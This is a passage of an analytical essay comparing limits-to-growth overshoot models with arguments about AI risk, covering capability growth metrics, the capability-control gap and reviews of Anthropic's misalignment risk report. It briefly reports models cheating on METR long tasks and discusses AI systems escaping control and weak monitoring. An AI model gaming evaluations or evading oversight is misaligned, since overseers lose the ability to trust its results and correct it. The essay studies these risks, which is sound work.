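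The damage was by then well beyond what people would have accepted in advance. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica kept accumulating until about 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's news release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The release also cites the last full international assessment, from 2022, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic, and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The executive summary of the next assessment is already available, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

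If we take 1980 as the year the limit was crossed, chemical levels peaked about twenty years later, and the Antarctic will have spent about 86 years beyond the limit before it recovers. Much of that time is because the large stock of chemicals declines slowly, which no treaty could have sped up.

A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and says long-term recovery is still on track. However, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery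 of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that recovery is being slowed by emissions from factories that use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products. The treaty exempts this use because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak.

A shortage of food eventually stops a reindeer herd from growing, and a shortage of cod eventually reduces the catch, but thinner ozone did not slow CFC production. Without a decision to stop, production could have continued while the damage grew, as in the earlier models where the growing stock does not depend on what it damages. That made the warning more important, but it also meant that governments could remove the cause without dismantling the economy. The case is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favorable, since a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes.

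### Prices, technology and the objections to World3

Economists objected mainly to what the world models left out. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, William Nordhaus (1973) complained that Jay Forrester had not drawn the relationships in his prototype of World3 from data, and that the model had no proper place for technical progress or substitution between resources. When copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, so builders use less of it, mining companies look for more, and telephone companies switch to glass fibre. This balancing loop can start working long before the copper is gone. When Nordhaus added technical progress and substitution, and let birth rates fall as incomes rose, the model no longer had to collapse.

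Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the population data by comparing a single relationship in the model with real birth rates, which reflect several influences at once. They may have a fair point about births, but they do not answer the objection about technology.

*Models of Doom* (1973), by H. S. D. Cole, Christopher Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex, examined World3 itself. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), technology mostly arrives as a one-off gain, such as a doubling of resources, which exponential growth soon uses up. The Sussex group instead let the supply of resources and the control of pollution improve by a small percentage every year, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely.

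A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters so much. Suppose a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate g. It will then last

ln(1 + gs)/g years.

The 1972 book estimated that petroleum reserves would last 31 years at the current rate of use, but only 20 years if use grew by 3.9 percent a year. With that growth, even five times the reserves would last only 50 years. But if technology reduces the amount needed per unit of output faster than output grows, total use shrinks at a rate d, and all future use adds up to only 1/d years of today's use. For example, if output grows by 3 percent a year and the amount needed per unit falls by 5 percent, d is 2 percent, and a reserve of 50 years at today's rate of use never runs out.

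The dispute is largely about which of two rates is higher, and neither side could settle it by running a computer model. The world's energy use per unit of output has usually fallen by only 1 or 2 percent a year, more slowly than output has grown, so efficiency alone has not stopped total energy use from growing. But mining and oil companies have kept adding to their reserves.

The model is also sensitive to some of its numbers. In *Parameter sensitivity of the 'Limits to Growth' world model*, Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) found that changing three numbers in the industrial sector by 10 percent each from 1975 onwards averted the collapse. The numbers were the capital needed per unit of output, the lifetime of that capital, and the share of output that people consume.

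In the World3 model, small changes to three assumptions remove most of the growth in industrial capital. The model assumes that producing $1 of output a year takes $3 of industrial capital, which lasts 14 years on average. If a third of output goes back into industrial capital, investment adds about 11 percent to the stock each year and wear removes about 7 percent, so the stock grows by 4 percent. If the capital needed rises to $3.30, its life shortens to 12.6 years, and consumption rises from 43 to 47 percent of output, leaving less to invest, then investment adds just under 9 percent and wear removes 8, so growth falls below 1 percent.

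The result undermines the model's forecast more than its mechanism. A critic can fairly say that nobody knows these numbers to within 10 percent, so nobody should trust the model's dates. But the collapse went away because growth nearly stopped, which is what *The Limits to Growth* recommended.

### The reply that technology is late and costly

Meadows and colleagues deny that World3 leaves out technology and markets. The model generously assumes that markets move investment to where it is needed almost without delay, and it includes birth control, substitution between resources and higher crop yields. In their view, critics treat technology as though it were available when needed and required no resources. Developing it takes years and uses capital, labour and energy that the economy also needs elsewhere.

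The 2004 edition tests this with scenarios that add one technology after another. With better pollution control, higher yields and protection against soil erosion, the simulated world avoids the crises of earlier scenarios but still collapses after 2070, because these technologies and the mining of poorer ores together cost more than the economy can afford. When the scenario also includes a programme to use resources more efficiently, population stays below 8 billion and there is no crash, but industrial output starts to decline around 2040 because so much capital goes into holding off shortages and pollution.

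They also argue that technology and markets serve whatever goals a society already has. Cod fishing supports this claim. Better equipment helped crews find the last dense groups of fish, and a high price for scarce fish is a reason to keep looking. High prices that lead a mining company to search for new ore can lead a fishing fleet to wipe out the stock, because a fishery usually has no owner who gains from waiting.

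This reply is effective against the claim that prices automatically prevent overshoot. It is less convincing as a defence of the World3 results, because the costs and delays of future technology are guesses. A modeller will get growth by assuming cheap, steady progress, or decline by assuming expensive, late progress. Christopher Freeman of the Sussex group made the same complaint when he called the model "Malthus with a computer".

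### Comparing World3 with the data

In *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008), Graham Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000 on population, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution. The scenarios were the standard run, one with comprehensive technology, and one in which society deliberately stabilises. The standard run matched the data best. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), he extended the data to about 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

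Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison used more recent data and four scenarios from the 2004 edition. The data fitted the doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology runs best and the stabilised world worst. In both of the closest runs, growth slows and stops within a decade or two. The doubled-resources run then collapses, while the technology run declines more gently, so Herrington left open whether a collapse would follow.

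In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted World3's parameters until the model matched the historical data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

These results are respectable for a model from 1972, since population, for instance, could easily have followed a different path. But they support the growth half of the curve, and the dispute is about the collapse. Until the turning point, a world heading for collapse looks much like one heading for a gentle plateau or another century of growth. Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios, for example, match the data about equally well but end differently.

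A fair test would also compare World3 with a rival forecast. Most of the variables rose smoothly over the period, so extending the 1970 trends in a straight line would have matched many of them too. A good fit supports World3 only to the extent that it beats such a forecast. Turner and Herrington compared World3 scenarios with one another, which can show which version of the model does best but not whether the model is right. The recalibration has a similar limitation, because it changes the model's numbers but keeps the structure that economists had objected to.

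The measurements also depend on judgement. Researchers must choose something to represent World3's generic pollution, and they have often chosen carbon dioxide. Remaining resources are the most uncertain quantity, because nobody can observe how much is left in the ground. Turner used a high and a low estimate for fossil fuels. This uncertainty matters because the amount of resources left determines when the simulated collapse comes.

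Some predictions of the standard run can now be checked. Turner's 2014 paper dates the start of the collapse to about 2015, when industrial output per person begins a steep decline, and has death rates rising from 2020. The physicist Tom Murphy, in Resilience's *Discovering limits to growth* (2011), also read the standard run as crashing "as soon as 2020". World industrial output per person has kept rising except in the pandemic year of 2020, and death rates jumped during the pandemic and then came back down. This is evidence against the standard run's timing, but not against the run with doubled resources, which turns down later.

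### Why the limit is hard to place

Critics of the overshoot-and-collapse model have pointed out that the expected shortages of oil, gas, copper, tin, zinc and other materials never came. Supporters can always reply that the resource base was larger than assumed, and Lofdahl, who is one of them, explains in *On the Confounding of Overshoot and Collapse Predictions by Economic Dynamics* why this is more than an excuse. Lofdahl agrees that the shortages never came, but says the forecasters had miscounted the resource base, which exploration, invention and substitution made much larger than it looked.

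Lofdahl then runs a small model of a population and its food supply repeatedly, starting with more food each time. With each increase, the population grows larger and collapses later, but it always collapses. An error in estimating the limit therefore changes the date and height of the peak, but not the pattern of growth followed by collapse. He also rejects the argument that a lack of shortages shows there is no limit, since exponential growth can continue without visible shortages until shortly before it ends.

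If use of a resource grows exponentially, doubling the resource makes it last roughly one doubling time longer. World industrial output doubled about every 19 years between 1930 and 2000, and in the 2004 edition of *Limits to Growth*, doubling the resources lets industry grow for 20 years longer. By the same reasoning, a tenfold error about the resource would shift the date by a little over three doubling times, or about 63 years. That is a large error in a forecast about the twentieth century, but the same tenfold error would shift the date less if use grew faster.

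Lofdahl's own example is the bubble in American technology shares. Barton Biggs, a strategist at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, warned in 1996 that share prices were unsustainable. At a debate in the summer of 1999, the audience voted against him by 180 to 2, and the NASDAQ index kept rising until 2000. Biggs was right that prices would fall, but he could not have known how much more money investors would put in first. He looked more wrong each year the market rose, even as the eventual fall became larger.

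The collapse in Lofdahl's model follows from its assumptions, because nothing replenishes the food. He partly admits this weakness in the argument. If invention keeps raising the limit as fast as use grows, as the Sussex group supposed, the extra resources prevent the collapse rather than postpone it. Lofdahl answers that limits cannot be extended indefinitely and that clean air, fresh water and arable land have no substitutes. This is plausible for a finite planet, but it needs evidence about those resources that the model doesn't provide. Without such evidence, a defender of the theory can explain any failed forecast by saying that the limit was further away than expected, and the theory then predicts nothing.

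*Limits to Growth* has made the same mistake about the limit more than once. In 2004 Meadows and colleagues expected world oil production to peak "probably within the next decade", but it was still rising after that decade ended, largely because American companies had learned to extract oil from shale. Meadows and colleagues had noted that known reserves of oil and gas grew faster than production between 1970 and 2000.

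A forecast can also fail because people heeded it, as Lofdahl notes. A 1980 prediction that CFCs would keep accumulating through the following century would have been wrong because of the Montreal Protocol. No such treaty explains why the predicted shortages of copper and tin didn't happen, so this defence has to be justified case by case.

Growth can run past a limit before anyone responds effectively, as it did with cod and ozone, and overuse can leave lasting damage. The record therefore justifies some confidence in the structure of the pattern, but very little in predicted dates, because forecasters have repeatedly put the limit in the wrong place, usually too close. Steep growth is the easy part to show in any new use of the pattern. The argument also needs separate reasons to think that there is a limit at roughly the stated level, that it will not keep moving (as AI research might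 move it in the case of AI), and that crossing it does harm that is hard to undo.

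## The AI argument and its first premise, fast growth

People who warn about AI seldom use the vocabulary of system dynamics, but it fits many of their arguments. Put in those terms, the case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability is growing fast.
2. There is a level of capability beyond which people cannot safely control AI systems.
3. Developers and governments correct course late.
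4. Falling behind weakens control capacity further.
5. Therefore, catastrophe is likely unless people deliberately slow AI down.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that capability will reach the limit, unless control capacity improves fast enough to keep the limit above it. If correction also comes late, capability passes the limit before anyone acts, which is overshoot. An overshoot can still end well, as the ozone case may. Premise 4 supports the step from overshoot to collapse, because people may never recover the control they have lost if control gets weaker the longer it lags.

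The limit in this argument is a safety boundary, meaning one that capability can cross without slowing down. Reindeer stop multiplying when they run out of lichen, but an AI system doesn't become harder to improve just because it has become too capable to control.

The conclusion goes beyond the premises in two places. The premises describe a loss of control, and getting from there to catastrophe requires the further claim that uncontrolled AI systems would do great and lasting harm. The premises also support either slower growth or a faster response as the remedy, since both work equally well in Hutchinson's equation. Anyone who argues for slowing AI therefore needs a reason to think that institutions can't speed up enough.

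### Who argues this way

Explicit comparisons between AI and *The Limits to Growth* are rare and mostly informal. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, points out that people mocked as "AI doomers" belong to an older and intellectually serious tradition of pessimism about technology, and he gives the 1972 book as an example, but he doesn't map AI onto World3. Much of his essay discusses the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argued in 1988 that societies grow more complex until the extra complexity uses more resources than it brings in, and that a shock can then bring them down. Tainter doubted that a nation could escape by slowing its own growth, since its rivals could then dominate it. The same objection applies to proposals for a single country or company to slow AI down.

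Advocates of a steady-state economy, one that stops growing, have also written about AI. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania" and describes a reinforcing loop in which an AI system rewrites its own code and gets better at rewriting it. But he takes his case for the danger from AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, and he doesn't model a delay or any erosion. Modellers at the research programme AI Safety Camp have built a simulation.

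The looser claim that technology advances too fast for the people who should manage it is much more common. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes it in detail. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier.

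Their main point is that progress would not speed everything up equally. People would still think, talk and learn at the usual pace, and many institutions have fixed schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in 2020 its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that speeding technology up tenfold would be like keeping it at its normal speed while people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

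This supports premises 1 and 3. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't argue that institutions would get worse as they fell behind, and they grant that AI advisers might help a lot. They also recommend preparing in advance, which shows again that someone can accept much of the argument without concluding that AI must slow down.

### What recorded debates show

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, measured how often people reason this way. They collected 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects and broke it down into chains of premises leading to a conclusion. A third model compared the two versions and resolved the differences. Two doctoral students then checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

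The method yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Of these, 209 were about existential risk, with 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then had the models group chains that relied on the same causal mechanism. Several of the pessimistic groups resemble parts of the overshoot argument.

| Mechanism | Chains | Speakers | Nearest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in general outgrows human wisdom and oversight | 11 | 10 | Growth, delay |
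| Self-improving AI escapes control | 10 | 10 | Growth, limit |
| Rapid AI progress outpaces safety and foresight | 9 | 9 | Growth, delay |
| Complacency and denial hold up safety work | 6 | 6 | Delay |
| Dependence on AI erodes the knowledge that civilisation needs | 1 | 1 | Erosion |

The claim that AI progress outpaces safety accounts for about 8 percent of the 115 pessimistic chains, or 17 percent together with the broader claim about technology. The largest single group, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is about a misaligned superintelligence that pursues goals with no place for people.

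The speakers in these interviews almost never mention erosion. Most assume instead that the AI system defeats its overseers or that the first serious failure is final. Their argument is usually an overshoot argument with a different ending, so premise 4 mostly needs support from other sources.

The counts come from one podcast with one host and many technical guests, so they are a poor guide to how common the argument is among the public. They are more useful for finding where optimists and pessimists disagree. When an optimist and a pessimist contradicted each other about existential risk, forecasts made up 26 percent of the underlying disagreements, although only 11 percent of their premises were forecasts. For instance, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but one of their basic disagreements is whether capability will arrive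 gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. According to Koçak and colleagues, four of their other disagreements follow from that one.

### The loops that drive growth

Two reinforcing loops drive AI capability. In one, better models bring in revenue, and developers spend it on chips to train and run even better models. Investors speed up the loop by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

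Computing power is the easiest part of this loop to measure. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year, or doubling about every five and a half months.

Better methods add to the effect of more hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that improvements made after the main training run gave perhaps another factor of three. They conclude that hardware and methods together produced progress as fast as if computation alone had grown more than thirtyfold a year. These factors are rough, since the 90 percent interval for growth in training computation between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, and the factor for improvements after the main training run is an informal estimate by the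 AI company Anthropic.

In the second loop, AI systems help researchers build better AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how strong this loop is. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up over the next year.

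The figure of two is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based it on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

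How fast AI improves depends heavily on whether the speed-up compounds. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every four months. If AI assistance halves that time once, capability will double every two months from then on, which is ordinary exponential growth at a higher rate. But if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 40 months. A single year of faster progress is compatible with either pattern.

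The loop may also have a step that AI hasn't yet sped up much. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that takes research judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful. If people still have to choose what to work on, their speed limits the loop even when AI does the rest of the work almost instantly.

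### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Models usually finish two-hour tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

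In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

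By then, the older tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR has warned since May 2026, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. How METR scores cheating can matter even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR found a horizon of 11.3 hours for the model when attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.

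The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that no human tester completed. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the curve is too high but rises at the same rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make those tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong as well.

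### Whether the growth is exponential

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania dispute that the trend is exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On this curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and has slowed since. A version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

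Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a slowdown. They treat capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training for step-by-step reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, and the second began to grow rapidly as the first was levelling off. They prove that multiplying several staggered S-curves together gives roughly exponential growth until the last one flattens. A smooth exponential trend could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and would end if no new ones followed.

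The S-curve matched the data better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But the two curves were fitted by different rules, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% error counts equally whether a model's horizon is four minutes or two hours. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts equally in both cases, and the last few models dominate the result.

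Newer models have since gone well past their curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height on the day of fastest growth. GPT-5 came out two months after that day with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling should be roughly four and a half hours at most. In early 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had changed some of its tasks by then, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The two-technology model did better for a while, because its forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and levelled off only after that. METR's November results show no levelling off on tasks with checkable answers.

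Ge and colleagues were wrong about the timing, but their point about breakthroughs still holds. As with World3, data from the rising part of a curve can't show where the curve will end. METR gives the same reason for not fitting S-curves, noting that tiny changes in the early data shift the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a reason to distrust any particular estimate, but a ceiling may still exist.

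Even a forecaster who started from the exponential trend underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the best model's time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor came out. At the long-run rate, that increase would have taken about eight months.

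The long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra had raised her guess to 24 in case progress had recently sped up. She gave about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought these forecasts were much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, though, because METR has few tasks that long and has often had to guess how long they would take people.

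Her forecasting error counts against the idea that growth was already slowing in early 2026. It is weak evidence about the years ahead because it involves one forecaster and one noisy measurement.

### Why the growth rate depends on the index

Populations, the computing power of chips, and revenue all have natural units, but AI capability doesn't. A herd that grows from 100 deer to 200 and then to 400 is growing exponentially, and it makes sense to count individual deer because 200 eat twice as much as 100. A model with a two-hour horizon can do things that a model with a one-hour horizon can't, but it isn't twice as capable in the way that one herd is twice as large as another.

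The same progress can therefore follow almost any rising curve. In the example below, a model's time horizon doubles every four months, and each doubling multiplies its odds of success on a given task by 2.7.

| Month | Time horizon | Doublings so far | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 1 | 12% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2 | 27% |
| 12 | 1 hour | 3 | 50% |
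| 16 | 2 hours | 4 | 73% |
| 20 | 4 hours | 5 | 88% |
| 24 | 8 hours | 6 | 95% |

For the same models, the second column grows exponentially, the third grows linearly, and the last follows an S-curve that has nearly levelled off. Most benchmarks report a percentage, so scores on them have to level off eventually, however fast the models are improving.

The choice of index is also a practical problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, estimating each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI was almost unrelated to how long people took. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

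Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But their method also gives each model an ability score with no natural unit, like a score on a school test, and these scores have risen in nearly a straight line over the same period. People can therefore describe AI progress as steady or explosive, depending on which measure they prefer.

The choice of tasks can also affect the estimated growth rate. When METR replaced its original set of tasks with a larger one in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates are compatible given their uncertainty. The finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed assumes that a point on the company's index represents the same amount of progress at every level.

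*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a time horizon that doubles every seven months and concludes that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct for task length. But the same trend can also be described as 1.7 doublings a year, or about ten in six years, and the data give no reason to prefer "1,000 times as capable" to "ten steps further".

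The problem also affects the thresholds from Hutchinson's equation, which depend on how many doublings fit into the delay. If a correction takes a year, the delay covers 2.8 doublings of the time horizon at the recent rate, enough for endless cycles in his model. It covers 2.2 doublings of the computation used in the largest training runs, at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give, which would cause an overshoot that eventually settles. The ability scores rise in a straight line, so they have no constant doubling time. The thresholds work for water fleas because births and food consumption depend on the number of fleas. To apply them to AI, someone would first have to show which index plays the same role as the number of fleas.

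Claims about a widening gap between capability and control have the same weakness. Suppose both could be measured in the same units, and capability rose from 10 to 100 while control capacity rose from 5 to 80. The difference between them has grown from 5 to 20, so on a linear scale control is falling behind. But capability has gone from 2 times control to 1.25 times, so on a logarithmic scale control is catching up. Capability is still ahead on either scale.

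The date when AI capability passes a safety boundary doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, because changing the scale moves the curve and the boundary together. Premise 1 is therefore more secure if it says that AI will get from the first clear warning to the boundary in less time than people need to correct course, rather than that capability grows exponentially. Recent progress makes a short interval plausible, at least for work with checkable answers, but nobody can estimate this interval without knowing where the boundary is.

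## The limit: what AI capability could exceed

AI also faces supply limits, which could include electricity, chips and training data. Unlike a safety boundary, these limits slow growth by themselves. The argument about AI catastrophe depends on a safety boundary, because running out of electricity would stop AI from improving but would not make it dangerous.

Two papers that apply system dynamics to AI's use of resources are mostly about supply. In *Limits to AI Growth*, Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) map the feedback loops that drive AI's growth and identify three limits that the industry is trying to overcome: diminishing returns from larger models, a shortage of human-made training data, and a shortage of electricity. As an example of diminishing returns, they cite an estimate that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-generated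 programs from about 65 to about 75 percent. They expect some of the industry's remedies to backfire, since training on AI-generated data can degrade later models and more efficient hardware encourages companies to build more of it. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) add data centres to World3 as a source of pollution. The model's other quantities respond as they expected, which shows that World3 can represent AI's environmental footprint. But the extra pollution is their own assumption, and it concerns AI's effect on the planet's limits rather than any limit on AI.

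Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that the social and environmental harm AI causes does not currently slow its growth, because nobody holds companies accountable for it. A safety boundary, B, works the same way. Unlike the carrying capacity K in the logistic equation, it does not appear in the equation for growth at all. If capability starts at C₀ and grows exponentially at a rate r, it reaches B after a time

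ln(B/C₀)/r

and grows just as fast the day after as the day before. Developers therefore can't tell from a slowdown that they are close. Someone has to measure the distance to the boundary and then decide to stop.

That decision would be unnecessary if a shortage of electricity or data made capability level off below B. But relying on such a shortage would mean relying on luck, because companies are spending heavily to prevent one, and better algorithms raise capability without extra electricity.

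Developers can also promise to stop when they reach a stated boundary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a public exchange about such a promise. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A flexible policy may lead to better decisions than a fixed rule, especially if the rule puts the boundary in the wrong place. But it also requires people to recognise the boundary and agree to stop each time, while competitors carry on.

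### The capability-control gap

Where the boundary lies depends on how well people can control AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as the capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the capability of the AI systems in a particular deployment, and C_control is the control capacity that applies to them. Control here means preventing a catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat recovery after one separately.

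The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control capacity:

dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt

They then suppose that a given set of safeguards has a critical value, G_crit, and becomes inadequate when G reaches it. Rearranging the terms puts the safety boundary at

C_AI = C_control + G_crit

The right-hand side is the counterpart of K. If control capacity grows, the boundary rises, so AI can become more capable without crossing it.

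Some invented numbers show why the direction of the gap does not settle whether a system is safe. Let G_crit be 30.

| Gap now | Change per year | Are the safeguards adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2 | Yes, for the next ten years |
| 35 | 0 | No |
| 50 | −3 | No, for nearly seven years |

Control is falling behind in the first row, but there is plenty of margin. In the last row, it is catching up, but people are relying on inadequate safeguards in the meantime. A gap that starts below the critical value will stay below it if the gap never widens and the critical value does not change.

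Real systems have no such numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki say that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. They suggest expressing capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards, such as how many actions someone has to check and how quickly.

Even then, a single total could mislead. Suppose a company tightens the rules on which websites its AI agents can reach, while its engineers fall behind in checking the code the agents write. The total for control might rise, but the stricter rules would not catch a dangerous flaw in the code. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend a separate requirement for each kind of failure. Some failures may also have no sharp threshold, because a safeguard can gradually become less reliable.

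A gap above the critical value would show that the safeguards against some harmful behaviour are too weak, but not how likely a catastrophe is. That would also depend on whether any system behaves that way, what damage follows, and whether people can repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a system's ability to do something harmful from its tendency to do it, and testing one provides little evidence about the other.

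The second premise of the catastrophe argument, that people can't safely control AI beyond some level of capability, therefore needs adjusting. An AI system that can only read a database can't delete it, however capable the system is. With permission to write to the database, the same system might be more than its supervisors can control. So that level depends on what people let each system do, and a company can cross it by giving a system more access, without improving the model. The premise is more plausible with the added claim that competition and convenience will lead people to give capable systems broad access, which would lower the level for widely used systems to one that AI could reach.

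### Whether AI has crossed the boundary

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether the evidence supports that rating. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would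 detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On this account, the gap was still acceptable in the summer of 2026 because C_AI was low enough. Good safeguards would have been a more reassuring reason, since they might keep working on a somewhat more capable model. Protection that comes from a model's weakness disappears as the model improves.

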